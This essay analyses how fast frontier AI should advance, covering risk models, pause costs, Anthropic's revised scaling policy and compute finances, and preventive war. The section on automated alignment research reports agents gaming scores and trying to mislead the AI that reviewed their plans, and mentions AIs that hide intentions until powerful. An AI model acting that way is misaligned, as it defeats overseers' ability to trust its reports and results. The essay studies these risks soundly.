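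| Months before the step | Misuse adds 0.1% a month | Misuse adds 1% a month | Misuse adds 0.1% a month, and no safety work after month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.3% | 7.0% | 4.3% |
| 6 | 2.6% | 8.0% | 4.6% |
| 12 | 1.7% | 12.5% | 5.2% |
| 24 | 2.4% | 24.0% | 6.4% |

Each month of safety work removes about a fifth of the remaining step risk. If misuse adds 0.1% risk a month, developers should wait about a year before releasing the next model. By then the step risk has fallen to about 0.5%, and another month of work would remove no more risk than misuse adds. If misuse adds 1% a month, they should release the model after less than three months. If safety work stops after the third month, waiting longer only prolongs the exposure to misuse.

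*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes a general case for speed. In its simplest model, each level of technology carries a fixed yearly risk of catastrophe. A society must pass through every dangerous level to reach a safe one, so moving faster lowers the total risk because it spends less time at each. If it stops at a dangerous level, catastrophe is eventually certain. In one example, the risk is 0.1% a year and still rising, but society will later become rich and careful enough to reduce it. Suddenly jumping ahead ten years in technology then raises the chance of long-term survival from 65% to about 65.7%.

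They then let the danger depend on the speed of progress, v. If the hazard at any moment is proportional to v^ζ (zeta), the total hazard over a given stretch of technology is proportional to

v^(ζ−1)

Doubling the speed of progress halves the total risk if ζ = 0, which is pure state risk, and doubles it if ζ = 2. If ζ = 1, speed makes no difference, just as six pulls of the trigger in Russian roulette are equally dangerous whether they take a minute or a year. People who want to slow AI down for safety are in effect claiming that ζ is above 1 because rushed developers test each model less thoroughly and learn less from the one before.

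In a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of growth is typically above zero and "may easily be high". *Strategy* (2026), an essay on the paper in the business newsletter 2PM, treats this as an argument against slowing down. But the safest rate may be above zero and still well below the current one. According to a passage 2PM quotes from the paper, faster growth raises step risk if ζ is above 1.

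The optimistic results also assume that governments respond well. As people get richer, they should be willing to give up more consumption for safety, so faster growth brings strict safety policy sooner. The researcher Carl Shulman objected that an earlier version, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, treated policy as a single decision by the whole world, according to a comment quoted on a forum page about the paper. Racing labs decide separately, and each ignores most of the danger it creates for the others. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could reverse their result.

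They also give an example closer to AI, in which safety measures improve over time at a rate that doesn't depend on how fast the technology advances. The hazard is A × (1 + t)^−2, where A is the level of technology and t is time. If A grows like the square root of 1 + t, the total hazard stays finite. If it grows like (1 + t)^1.5, the total grows without limit and a catastrophe is certain. Some AI safety work is like this because a six-month experiment takes six months at any rate of progress. Their main results concern technology as a whole, so they don't rule out slowing frontier AI while vaccines and other protective technologies advance as fast as possible.

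### What a pause could cost

A pause might cause a jump in progress afterwards, because companies would keep collecting chips and researchers would keep having ideas. Suppose that chips and algorithms each account for half of AI progress, and that a 12-month pause stops work on algorithms and large training runs but not the production of chips. When the pause ends, developers can make six months' worth of progress almost at once. Safety researchers gain 12 months with the old models but lose the six months they would have spent with slightly better ones. If a month with the better models is more than twice as useful to them as a month with the old ones, the pause leaves them worse off.

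Manufacturers would probably make fewer chips during a pause on training, as CeSIA notes, but factories would still deliver earlier orders, and companies would still want chips to serve customers. Governments could limit the jump in training compute after the pause by capping how much more each new model may use than the last, so that developers used up the surplus over several generations. Governments would have to enforce this cap while every developer was eager to catch up.

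Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). If a company goes on improving its models internally during such a pause, the public will face another kind of jump, because the change will be bigger when the pause ends. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, warns that built-up progress could harm a society that has had no chance to adapt to it.

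Slow progress can also make people less careful. Manhattan Project scientists checked whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and scientists at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, checked whether their new collider could destroy the Earth. Both projects had a clear moment of danger, which a slow take-off may lack. Ten successive models with a 2% risk of disaster each carry a combined risk of about 18%, which few people would accept in a single step. Every model that causes no disaster also makes the next warning sound more alarmist.

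When AI advances in small steps, engineers can catch problems while they are still minor. That helps if dangerous behaviour first appears in a mild form, but not if an AI behaves well only until it is powerful enough to do as it likes. Deciding in advance which test results would stop development could make developers more careful, if they keep to the decision.

Another objection is that a pause now would come too early. Researchers would know better what they were dealing with once AI was close to dangerous capability, more people would be working on the problem, and AI could help them. Carlsmith recommends "building the brakes", so that companies and governments can slow down if they get stronger evidence that they need to. But nobody knows exactly when AI will get that close, and by then developers will have more money at stake. A leader that slows down alone will also lose its lead if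 it waits too long. Some preparation has to start early in any case, because it takes years to train researchers or negotiate a treaty.

### Whether AI-run safety research can keep up

Safety researchers would need less extra time if AI sped up their work as much as it sped up capability research. Carlsmith thinks automated alignment research is crucial because human researchers are too few and too slow, but he expects the AIs doing it to need time too.

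In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how well AI can do part of this work. They used Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open-weight models, such as deception, flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five AI agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. It then started again, with access to the other agents' results.

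The score combined three to five benchmarks, and a method got zero unless it improved all of them. The researchers also rejected methods that made a model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. Agents couldn't copy answers from a stronger model, and they never saw an additional benchmark that the researchers kept for the final test.

The top-scoring method improved performance on this hidden benchmark for all ten problems. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and, in almost every case, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers.

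The comparison with people favours the agents because the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours each to develop an idea but couldn't test and revise it, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct contest for this reason. At $4 an hour each, five agents cost less than $1,000 for two days, excluding the chips they used for training, while one person cost $1,200 for eight hours.

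Another of their experiments was closer to what developers would need in a take-off, when weaker AI may have to align stronger AI. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an alignment test, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the test covered only the same ten problems.

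The researchers found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the AI that reviewed its plans. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. They warn that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so an agent that tried harder might be harder to catch.

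The study covers only problems that researchers already know how to measure. When the agents worked with a single benchmark, their improvements didn't carry over to other tests, so even familiar problems required several good measures. Chen and colleagues cite *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, on the danger that when research is hard to check, an AI's mistakes may get past the people judging it. Research on AIs that hide their intentions from their developers would be hard to check in this way.

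The time experiments take is a further limit. The agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour of training to test. But some failures may appear only after an AI has worked on its own for days, and researchers might need many such runs to study them. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

Safety research could speed up and still fall behind capabilities. If AI did half of the work ten times as fast, safety research as a whole would go about 1.8 times as fast. If capabilities advanced at twice their old pace, roughly what METR estimated for Anthropic, researchers would then do about 90% as much safety work per generation of models as before. At four times the old pace, they would do about 45% as much. Companies could make up the difference by giving safety a larger share of their compute,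 although Gan found that racing labs respond to a required increase by going faster, which cancels part of the benefit.

### How Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause

A company can protect the time its safety work needs by promising in advance to stop if that work falls behind. Anthropic made such a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, which set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the safeguards required at each. The original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outpaced its safeguards.

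Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the change as a move from a binary trigger to more flexible responses. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one as good or better, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*.

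Anthropic gave competition as a main reason for dropping its core safety pledge. NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government* reports that its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". He added that, with AI advancing so rapidly, one company's promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic had hoped that other companies would adopt similar policies and that these would become industry standards or shape laws, but by its own account only part of this happened.

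Kaplan's claim that stopping would help nobody is debatable. In Gan's model, a lab that slows down drastically on its own makes a catastrophe less likely, but the model assumes that all labs are equally dangerous at any given pace. Anthropic argues in its new policy that if one developer paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". If Anthropic's rivals are much less careful, its absence from the frontier could help far less than Gan's model suggests, or even do harm. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in concluding that stopping would not help.

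On the day the new policy took effect, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until the end of the week to allow unrestricted military use of its models or risk losing its contract. That dispute was about surveillance and autonomous weapons, and it probably didn't cause the policy change. At least one goal in the new safety plan dates from 19 February, five days before the ultimatum.

Anthropic has replaced the pledge with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for its safety work, and Risk Reports, which outside experts review. One goal was to build an internal system that could find ways round the company's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders whom Anthropic rewards for doing so. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and the company finished on 6 October 2026, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).

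Meeting a demanding goal almost three months early is an achievement, but a goal with a date doesn't tie safeguards to capabilities as the old pledge did. Suppose a company sets a January deadline for safeguards because it expects a dangerous capability then, but the capability arrives the previous July. The old pledge would require the company to have its safeguards in July or stop development, whereas the dated goal would let it continue for six months without them. This difference matters more as progress becomes faster and less predictable.

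The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down without help from regulators, according to Semafor. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed principles for AI legislation and described voluntary steps the company was taking. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the principles include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Such a law would also bind the American rivals whose speed Anthropic blamed for the end of its pledge, but not developers in China.

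## Company investment when the pace is uncertain

Building a data centre and filling it with chips takes a year or two. A frontier developer therefore has to order its compute before it knows how capable its next models will be or how much customers will pay for them.

Amodei described this problem in February 2026 in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and stood at an annual rate of about $10 billion. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, and Anthropic could order $1 trillion a year of compute on that assumption. But if revenue then came to only $800 billion, Amodei said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. He was fairly confident that extremely capable AI would arrive within a few years, but much less sure how soon it would bring in trillions in revenue. He thought the delay could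 be one year, two or just possibly five. So Anthropic ordered less compute than tenfold growth would require and accepted that it might have to turn customers away.

### Buying too much or too little

In Amodei's simplified picture of the industry, a company spends $100 billion a year on compute, half to serve customers and half for research. Its customers pay $150 billion, so it makes a profit of $50 billion. Suppose a company with revenue of $15 billion this year expects tenfold growth and orders $100 billion of compute for next year. A cautious rival of the same size orders $30 billion, enough for threefold growth. The table shows each company's profit or loss next year, counting compute as the only cost.

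| Demand next year | Ordered for tenfold growth | Ordered for threefold growth, half kept for research | Ordered for threefold growth, customers served first |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15bn (growth a year late) | −$85bn | −$15bn | −$15bn |
| $45bn (threefold) | −$55bn | +$15bn | +$15bn |
| $75bn (fivefold) | −$25bn | +$15bn | +$45bn |
| $150bn (tenfold) | +$50bn | +$15bn | +$60bn |

If growth arrives a year late, a company that placed the large order loses almost six times its revenue. A profit of $50 billion a year would later repay the loss in under two years, but the company needs a lender until then. Suppose growth comes either on time or a year late. The large order then has a higher expected profit than the small one with half kept for research only if growth is more than two-thirds likely to come on time. The true threshold is higher, because this calculation includes later profits that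 a bankrupt company would never collect.

A company that buys too little compute can still look successful. When demand grows tenfold, the cautious company can make more profit than the bold one by using all its compute for customers, but it then does no research and still turns away $60 billion of business. If it could instead rent extra compute at short notice for twice the contract price, it could meet all the demand and make $50 billion, the same as the bold company, but with less than a third of the bold company's research compute. However, there may be little compute to rent in a boom. Amodei concluded that profits in this industry are mostly a sign that a company underestimated demand, and losses a sign that it overestimated demand.

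### What Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic underestimated demand. Amodei later said that the company had planned for tenfold growth, but that revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, a rate of about 80-fold a year. The accounts show that first-quarter revenue was about 2.3 times the previous quarter's, a rate of a little under 30-fold a year. Amodei's figures for earlier years are also higher than those in the accounts. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't really understand the risks* (2026) reports that he put 2025 revenue at $9–10 billion, about twice the figure in the accounts. He was probably quoting annualized sales at the end of each period.

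Anthropic had bought most of its compute 12 to 18 months before demand surged, so the surge made that compute far more profitable. Revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Anthropic made its first operating profit that quarter, $974 million. In the third quarter it made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed largely on $5 billion of compute bought on short-term contracts. Short-term contracts cost significantly more than multiyear ones, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026).

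Revenue growth also slowed abruptly, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. At annual rates, that is a fall from about 36-fold growth to less than fivefold. Amodei had said that a company that placed orders expecting tenfold growth would go bankrupt if it grew only fivefold.

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. It and some existing shareholders raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Six technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). US rules require a prospectus to include audited accounts for full years, but the latest quarters don't have to be audited. The table combines yearly figures from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*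 (2026) with newer ones from The Tech Portal and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

| Figure | Amount | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2023, 2024 and 2025 | $41m, $386m and $4.59bn | Audited | Financial Express |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96bn | Company-stated, unaudited | EconoTimes |
| Cash and short-term investments, 30 September | $131.8bn | Company-stated, unaudited | The Tech Portal |
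| Commitments to buy or lease, mostly compute | $895.4bn | Company-stated, unaudited | The Tech Portal |
| Part of this due within 12 months | $69.8bn | Company-stated, unaudited | The Tech Portal |
| Other expected compute payments | $150–175bn | Estimate | EconoTimes |

Earlier reports gave lower totals for the commitments. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), Reuters reported at least $518 billion from a confidential draft, about 80% of it payable whether or not Anthropic uses the compute, while MarketWatch reached $807 billion by including spending that may never happen.

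Only about half of the $895.4 billion falls due before the end of 2030, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*, which also makes the total less alarming. The amount due in the first 12 months roughly equals a year's revenue at the third-quarter pace. After that, the commitments average about $116 billion a year until the end of 2030. On Amodei's simplified ratios, Anthropic would need about $174 billion of annual revenue to support them, or 2.6 times the third-quarter pace. It would reach that level in under nine months if revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter. With the money from the share sales, its cash would also cover these commitments for about two years without any revenue, if it had no other costs. A one-year delay would therefore be expensive for Anthropic but probably wouldn't bankrupt it.

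A longer delay would be harder to survive, because Anthropic's customers can leave much more easily than Anthropic can leave its own compute contracts. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that most customers pay according to use and can cut back with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had contracts for about $10.8 billion of future sales but had committed to at least $265.6 billion of purchases. Its most flexible large contract, with Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, could cost up to $120.5 billion. Anthropic can end it on 90 days' notice from early 2027, and that right is worth more when nobody can predict demand.

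### Research or customers

A company that expects rapid progress has more reason to use its compute for research, both to improve its next model and to avoid falling behind. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on compute to serve paying customers and at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware. It did so while customers wanted more compute than it could supply. This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's claim that demand, rather than the company, determines the split.

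Patel argued that a company expecting powerful AI should put well over half its compute into research and accept losses. Amodei replied that research spending has diminishing returns. In his example, raising research from 50% to 70% of a $100 billion budget buys a model only about 1.4 times as large, and the extra $20 billion might earn more if spent on serving customers. A company without revenue also can't raise money for next year's compute.

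Amodei's reply depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of Anthropic's business plan and warning that the company will lose to rivals without it. If this reading is right, the return on research includes faster work on every later model, which Amodei's example leaves out.

### How long a model earns money

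Amodei also described a typical model that costs $1 billion to train and brings in $4 billion over the following year, with $1 billion spent on serving customers. If revenue and serving costs are spread evenly over the year, the model makes $250 million a month and repays its training cost in four months. If a better rival takes all its customers after three months, the model loses $250 million. If the model keeps its customers for the full year, it makes $2 billion. Even then the company can lose money, because it may be spending $10 billion on the next model.

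Faster AI progress gives a company a reason to release a finished model quickly, in addition to any larger reward for being first. It also makes an expensive training run riskier, unless the data and methods help with later models.

Customers respond to quality, though they don't all leave at once. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter partly to unpopular models and a strong competitor, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra wasn't released until September, so it can't explain much of a slowdown measured from July. A developer's own new models also replace its old ones. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5, released in September, cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5.

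### Who takes the risk

Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 but had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Other companies finance the buildings and chips, relying on Anthropic's promise to pay. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* cites reports that lenders were being sought in June for a chip lease worth about $36 billion. Even Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

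Shareholders gain if AI revenue grows faster than expected, but a lender gets only the agreed interest. Suppose a lender wants an average return of 5% and would recover half its money if the borrower failed. It must charge about 8% interest if the chance of failure is 5%, and about 19% if the chance is 20%. A wider range of forecasts can therefore make borrowing more expensive by raising the chance of failure, even if the average forecast stays the same. Rapid hardware progress adds to the risk because older chips lose value as collateral once better ones are available.

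Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its partners might fail to raise the money for the chips it has contracted to use. If lenders withdraw because they expect slower growth, the resulting shortage of compute can itself slow growth.

Suppliers have a different reason to invest, since some of their money can come back to them as orders. The $26 billion private sale went to AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains that Amazon and Google are also investors, and that they and Microsoft sell Anthropic compute, resell its models and compete with it. Investment from a supplier is therefore weaker evidence of confidence in AI revenue than the same sum from an outsider.

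### Would a slower frontier end the boom?

After Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, the asset manager Invesco told investors that demand for compute came mainly from better models and wider adoption, and that a slowdown would threaten the first source. It expected the effect on the investment boom to be brief, partly because it doubted that developers would slow down. Invesco has an interest in keeping its clients invested, but its distinction between the two sources of demand is useful.

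At Anthropic, research creates more demand for compute than customers do. Based on its first-half figures, halving research and internal use would free about $3 billion of compute, and a doubling of customer use would absorb all of it. If customer use grew as fast as third-quarter revenue, it would double in less than six months. But Invesco also thinks that better models and adoption reinforce each other. If so, slower progress in models would also slow the growth in customer use.

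Companies that build data centres are more exposed, because their sales depend on how fast compute grows. Suppose the industry has 10 gigawatts of data centres and triples its total every year. It builds 20 gigawatts in the first year and expects to build 60 in the second. If the total only doubles in the second year, the industry needs 30 new gigawatts, half of what its suppliers prepared for.

Investors had become more cautious by November. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reports that the AI rally had weakened because of concerns about capital spending and demand. One investor quoted in the article thought the market was moving on from "compute at any cost". Yet Anthropic's shares rose more than 34% on their first day, so buyers either did not expect a slowdown or did not think it would harm the company much.

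Developers might profit from slowing down together. Maya Mikhailov, who runs Savvi AI, argues in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* that they would save billions on training and could sell the models they already have. In Amodei's example, a model makes $2 billion if it stays competitive for 12 months but loses $250 million if it stays competitive for only three. A developer that slows down alone loses out, because rivals overtake its models while its compute bills stay the same. Anthropic's prospectus suggests that it won't slow down alone, according to Mowshowitz. That position fits both its commercial interest and its stated concern about safety, so it is poor evidence of which matters more to the company.

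The compute contracts add to the pressure. Anthropic told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to pay for them. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as safety required and not to "bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that the company had already delayed training a powerful model over security concerns. That gives the promise some support, although the company made the decision while its revenue was soaring.

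### Would customers use the extra time?

An opinion article in The National argues that a slower frontier would help businesses, because most are far from making full use of the AI they have. It cites a Stanford survey in which 88% of organisations used AI in at least one business function in 2025, but AI agent use was in single digits in almost every function. It also cites research from the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis, which found that by August 2025 people were using generative AI for 5.7% of their working hours. Besides the reorganisation that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, companies have to connect models to their own data.

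These figures show plenty of room for adoption, but they don't show that rapid progress is holding it back. A firm might wait because it expects a better model soon, in which case a pause in progress would help. But a firm that is short of skilled staff or usable data can solve those problems while models improve. The figures also predate most of the growth in Anthropic's revenue.

Heavy users have kept up with the new models. Customers who had been with Anthropic for a year were spending about nine times as much by September 2026, according to The Indian Express. Mikhailov says that most enterprise customers don't use the most advanced models, but PYMNTS also cites data from the payments company Ramp showing that the top 1% of businesses provide the vast majority of AI developers' enterprise revenue. Anthropic's five largest customers account for about a quarter of its revenue. Slower progress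 in frontier models might therefore help thousands of firms still learning to use AI, while developers' income would depend mostly on whether a few heavy users kept buying more of the same models.

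## Sudden shifts of power between states

A company that falls behind in AI may lose its customers, but a government has more to fear, because a much stronger rival could dictate terms to it. Unlike a company, a government that expects to fall behind can also use force while it still has a good chance of winning.

War is destructive, so two rational governments can usually both do better by striking a bargain than by fighting. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 1, each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and the fighting would destroy a fifth of its value. Each can expect 0.4 from a war but would get 0.5 from an even split. *Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995), gives reasons why states sometimes fail to reach such a bargain. One is the commitment problem, in which one side will later be strong enough to break the bargain and cannot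 credibly promise not to. The promise isn't credible because no higher authority can hold a great power to it, the way a court can hold a company to a contract.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traced several kinds of conflict to the same cause, a large and rapid shift in power. A declining state may attack before its rival grows stronger. A state may also strike first because attacking first brings a big advantage. Or it may refuse to give up territory, such as the Golan Heights, that would strengthen its opponent in the next dispute.

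### When a declining state attacks

In Fearon's model of preventive war, a rising state and a declining state divide something worth 1 every year. If they fight, the winner takes all of it for good. The calculation uses four quantities:

- p₁ is the rising state's chance of winning a war this year.
- p₂ is its chance of winning a war from next year on.
- δ (delta) is how much a gain next year is worth compared with the same gain now. At δ = 0.9, it is worth 90% as much.
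- c is what a war costs the declining state, paid once and measured in years' worth of the whole stake.

Receiving the whole stake every year for ever is worth 1/(1 − δ), or 10 if δ = 0.9. A declining state that attacks now can therefore expect

(1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c

If it waits a year, a war is worth only (1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − c, and the rising state has no reason to offer it more than that. The rising state can be generous this year, but it can't hand over more than the whole stake. The best the declining state can get from peace is therefore

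1 + δ[(1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − c]

It attacks if a war now is worth more than this. Multiplying both expressions by 1 − δ and cancelling what they share gives Fearon's condition:

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

The derivation assumes that the declining state would rather fight next year than surrender everything, which requires p₂ + c(1 − δ) to be at most 1. If this sum exceeds 1, the declining state's future after it weakens is worth zero, and one has to compare the two options directly.

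### Why the speed of the shift matters

Suppose δ = 0.9 and c = 2, and the rising state's chance of winning will jump from 50% to 80% within a year. A war now is worth 3 to the declining state (half of 10, minus 2), and a war next year is worth nothing. Peace is worth at most 1, so the declining state attacks. Fearon's condition is also met, because 0.22 is larger than 0.02. To prevent the war, the rising state would have to hand over three times this year's whole stake. It could promise to hand over the rest later, but by then it could take everything.

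Suppose instead that the same rise takes six years, at five percentage points a year. A war next year is still worth 2.5 to the declining state, so the rising state can prevent an attack this year by giving up 75% of the stake (3 minus 90% of 2.5). The share it has to offer falls to 50% by the sixth year, and then to nothing. The declining state ends up just as weak as in the sudden case, but its rival can offer enough each year to prevent an attack.

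| Time the rise from 50% to 80% takes | Share of the stake needed to prevent an attack in the first year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 300% | War |
| 2 years | 165% | War |
| 3 years | 120% | War |
| 4 years | 97.5% | Peace |
| 6 years | 75% | Peace |

In this example, war breaks out if power shifts by more than about eight percentage points a year. A take-off that brought the same total shift in power would lead to war if it took three years but not if it took four. The limit depends on the values chosen, but a shift that takes only a few months leaves the rising state very little time to compensate anyone.

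If the cost of war, c, were 5 instead of 2, attacking now would be worth nothing, and the declining state would do better to accept whatever it could get this year and then give up everything. With these odds, no shift in power is large or sudden enough to make war worthwhile if c is more than 4.

The theory does not explain every war. It implies that a rising state should avoid war because it will be stronger later, but Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that weak and rising states do sometimes start wars, as Germany and Japan did in the Second World War. Powell also describes how war can start without a sudden shift in power. A state may attack because deterring its rival year after year would cost more than trying to remove the threat. Two states that had to match each other's spending on AI for decades could reach that point even if progress was slow.

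Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object in *The Armed Peace* that the theory doesn't explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. Fearon's model assumes that the winner takes everything permanently. An attack on a rival's data centres would not achieve that, because the rival would keep its engineers and probably its software, and would start rising again. In the model, delaying the shift by a year is worth at most about one year's stake to the declining state. War would be a bad way to gain that delay if the state lost twice that much by fighting, but sabotage could be a good way if it lost little.

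### Would AI shift power this way?

A LessWrong essay, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies Fearon's theory to the period before one state develops superintelligence and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war. If a lead of a few months could turn into a decisive strategic advantage, rivals would have little reason to trust the leader's promise not to exploit it.

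A government will act on a sudden shift of power only if it believes one is coming. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, and that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Such doubts would make a preventive war less likely, even if the danger to the weaker state were real.

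But a government doesn't have to be certain of the shift before it attacks. In the one-year example, suppose the declining state thinks the odds might stay at 50% instead of jumping to 80%. It attacks if it gives the jump more than about a 26% chance. A false belief that a breakthrough is approaching can therefore start a war that an accurate forecast would have prevented.

Secrecy makes such mistakes more likely. Fearon recounts that before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan's chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once, while Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. Japan had much better intelligence, but it couldn't prove its strength without giving away its plans. AI creates the same difficulty, because a state that shows it can break into a rival's military network also shows the rival which weaknesses to fix.

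Researchers disagree about whether faster progress makes this uncertainty more or less dangerous. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by RAND, presents both views. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI in which nobody knows what rivals can do. She argues that a shorter one could be safer if governments can follow one another's progress. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that the pace itself is the danger, because the Cold War rivals had years to develop doctrines, talks and hotlines, while AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months.

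Kreps's condition is hard to meet because the more a lead is worth, the more reason developers have to keep their best models and methods secret. A fast take-off would shorten the period of uncertainty, but each month of it would be more dangerous because power could shift much further before anyone noticed.

Fearon himself raises a stronger objection in the same collection. He doubts that AGI would cause a large shift in military power between nuclear-armed states. However brilliant a new weapon's design, people still have to fund it, build it and train soldiers to use it, and AGI can't remove all their disagreements. Nuclear weapons also let a weak state destroy an invader's cities without defeating its army. North Korea has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it very hard to invade.

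To be safe from a rival's nuclear weapons, a state with AGI would have to destroy them all at once or stop nearly all of those that survived. Fearon thinks neither is likely. An attack on submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stores involves thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse together, and the defender can add decoys or find new ways to deliver its bombs. In terms of his earlier model, nuclear weapons make war extremely destructive and keep the rising state's chance of winning from growing much. The declining state would then have less reason to attack, because the shift would threaten it less and a war would do it more harm.

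But some of these defences take years to build. Fearon accepts that time lags could matter in conventional war, where a state with better AI might seize territory before its opponent adapts. A government may also fear for its nuclear deterrent even if Fearon is right. Rendall and colleagues warn that unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. Such worries are especially dangerous when attacking first brings an advantage. Suppose each side has a 65% chance of winning if it attacks first and a 35% chance if it is attacked, and a war would cost each side a tenth of the stake. The 30-point advantage of attacking first exceeds their combined costs of 20 points, so no division of the stake would leave both sides without a reason to attack.

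### Deterrence by threatening AI projects

A state that fears a rival's AI project can threaten to disrupt the project instead of going to war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that such threats will deter the great powers from trying to monopolize superintelligence. It calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Eric Schmidt, who formerly ran Google; and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI.

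"Superintelligence Strategy" (2025) argues that a rival's superintelligence would threaten other states whether or not the rival could control it, so they would act before the project was complete. They might begin with spying and covert sabotage, then move on to open cyberattacks or, in the worst case, strikes on data centres. A government that expected this would see little point in trying to dominate the others. The result could be a stalemate that delays superintelligence and gives states time to agree on inspections.

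Hendrycks and colleagues think this stalemate is already the default, because disrupting a large AI project is much easier than protecting it. Building data centres deep underground, for example, could take three to five times as long as building them above ground. To keep the stalemate from turning into a war, they want states to make clear which actions would provoke which responses, and to build large data centres far from cities.

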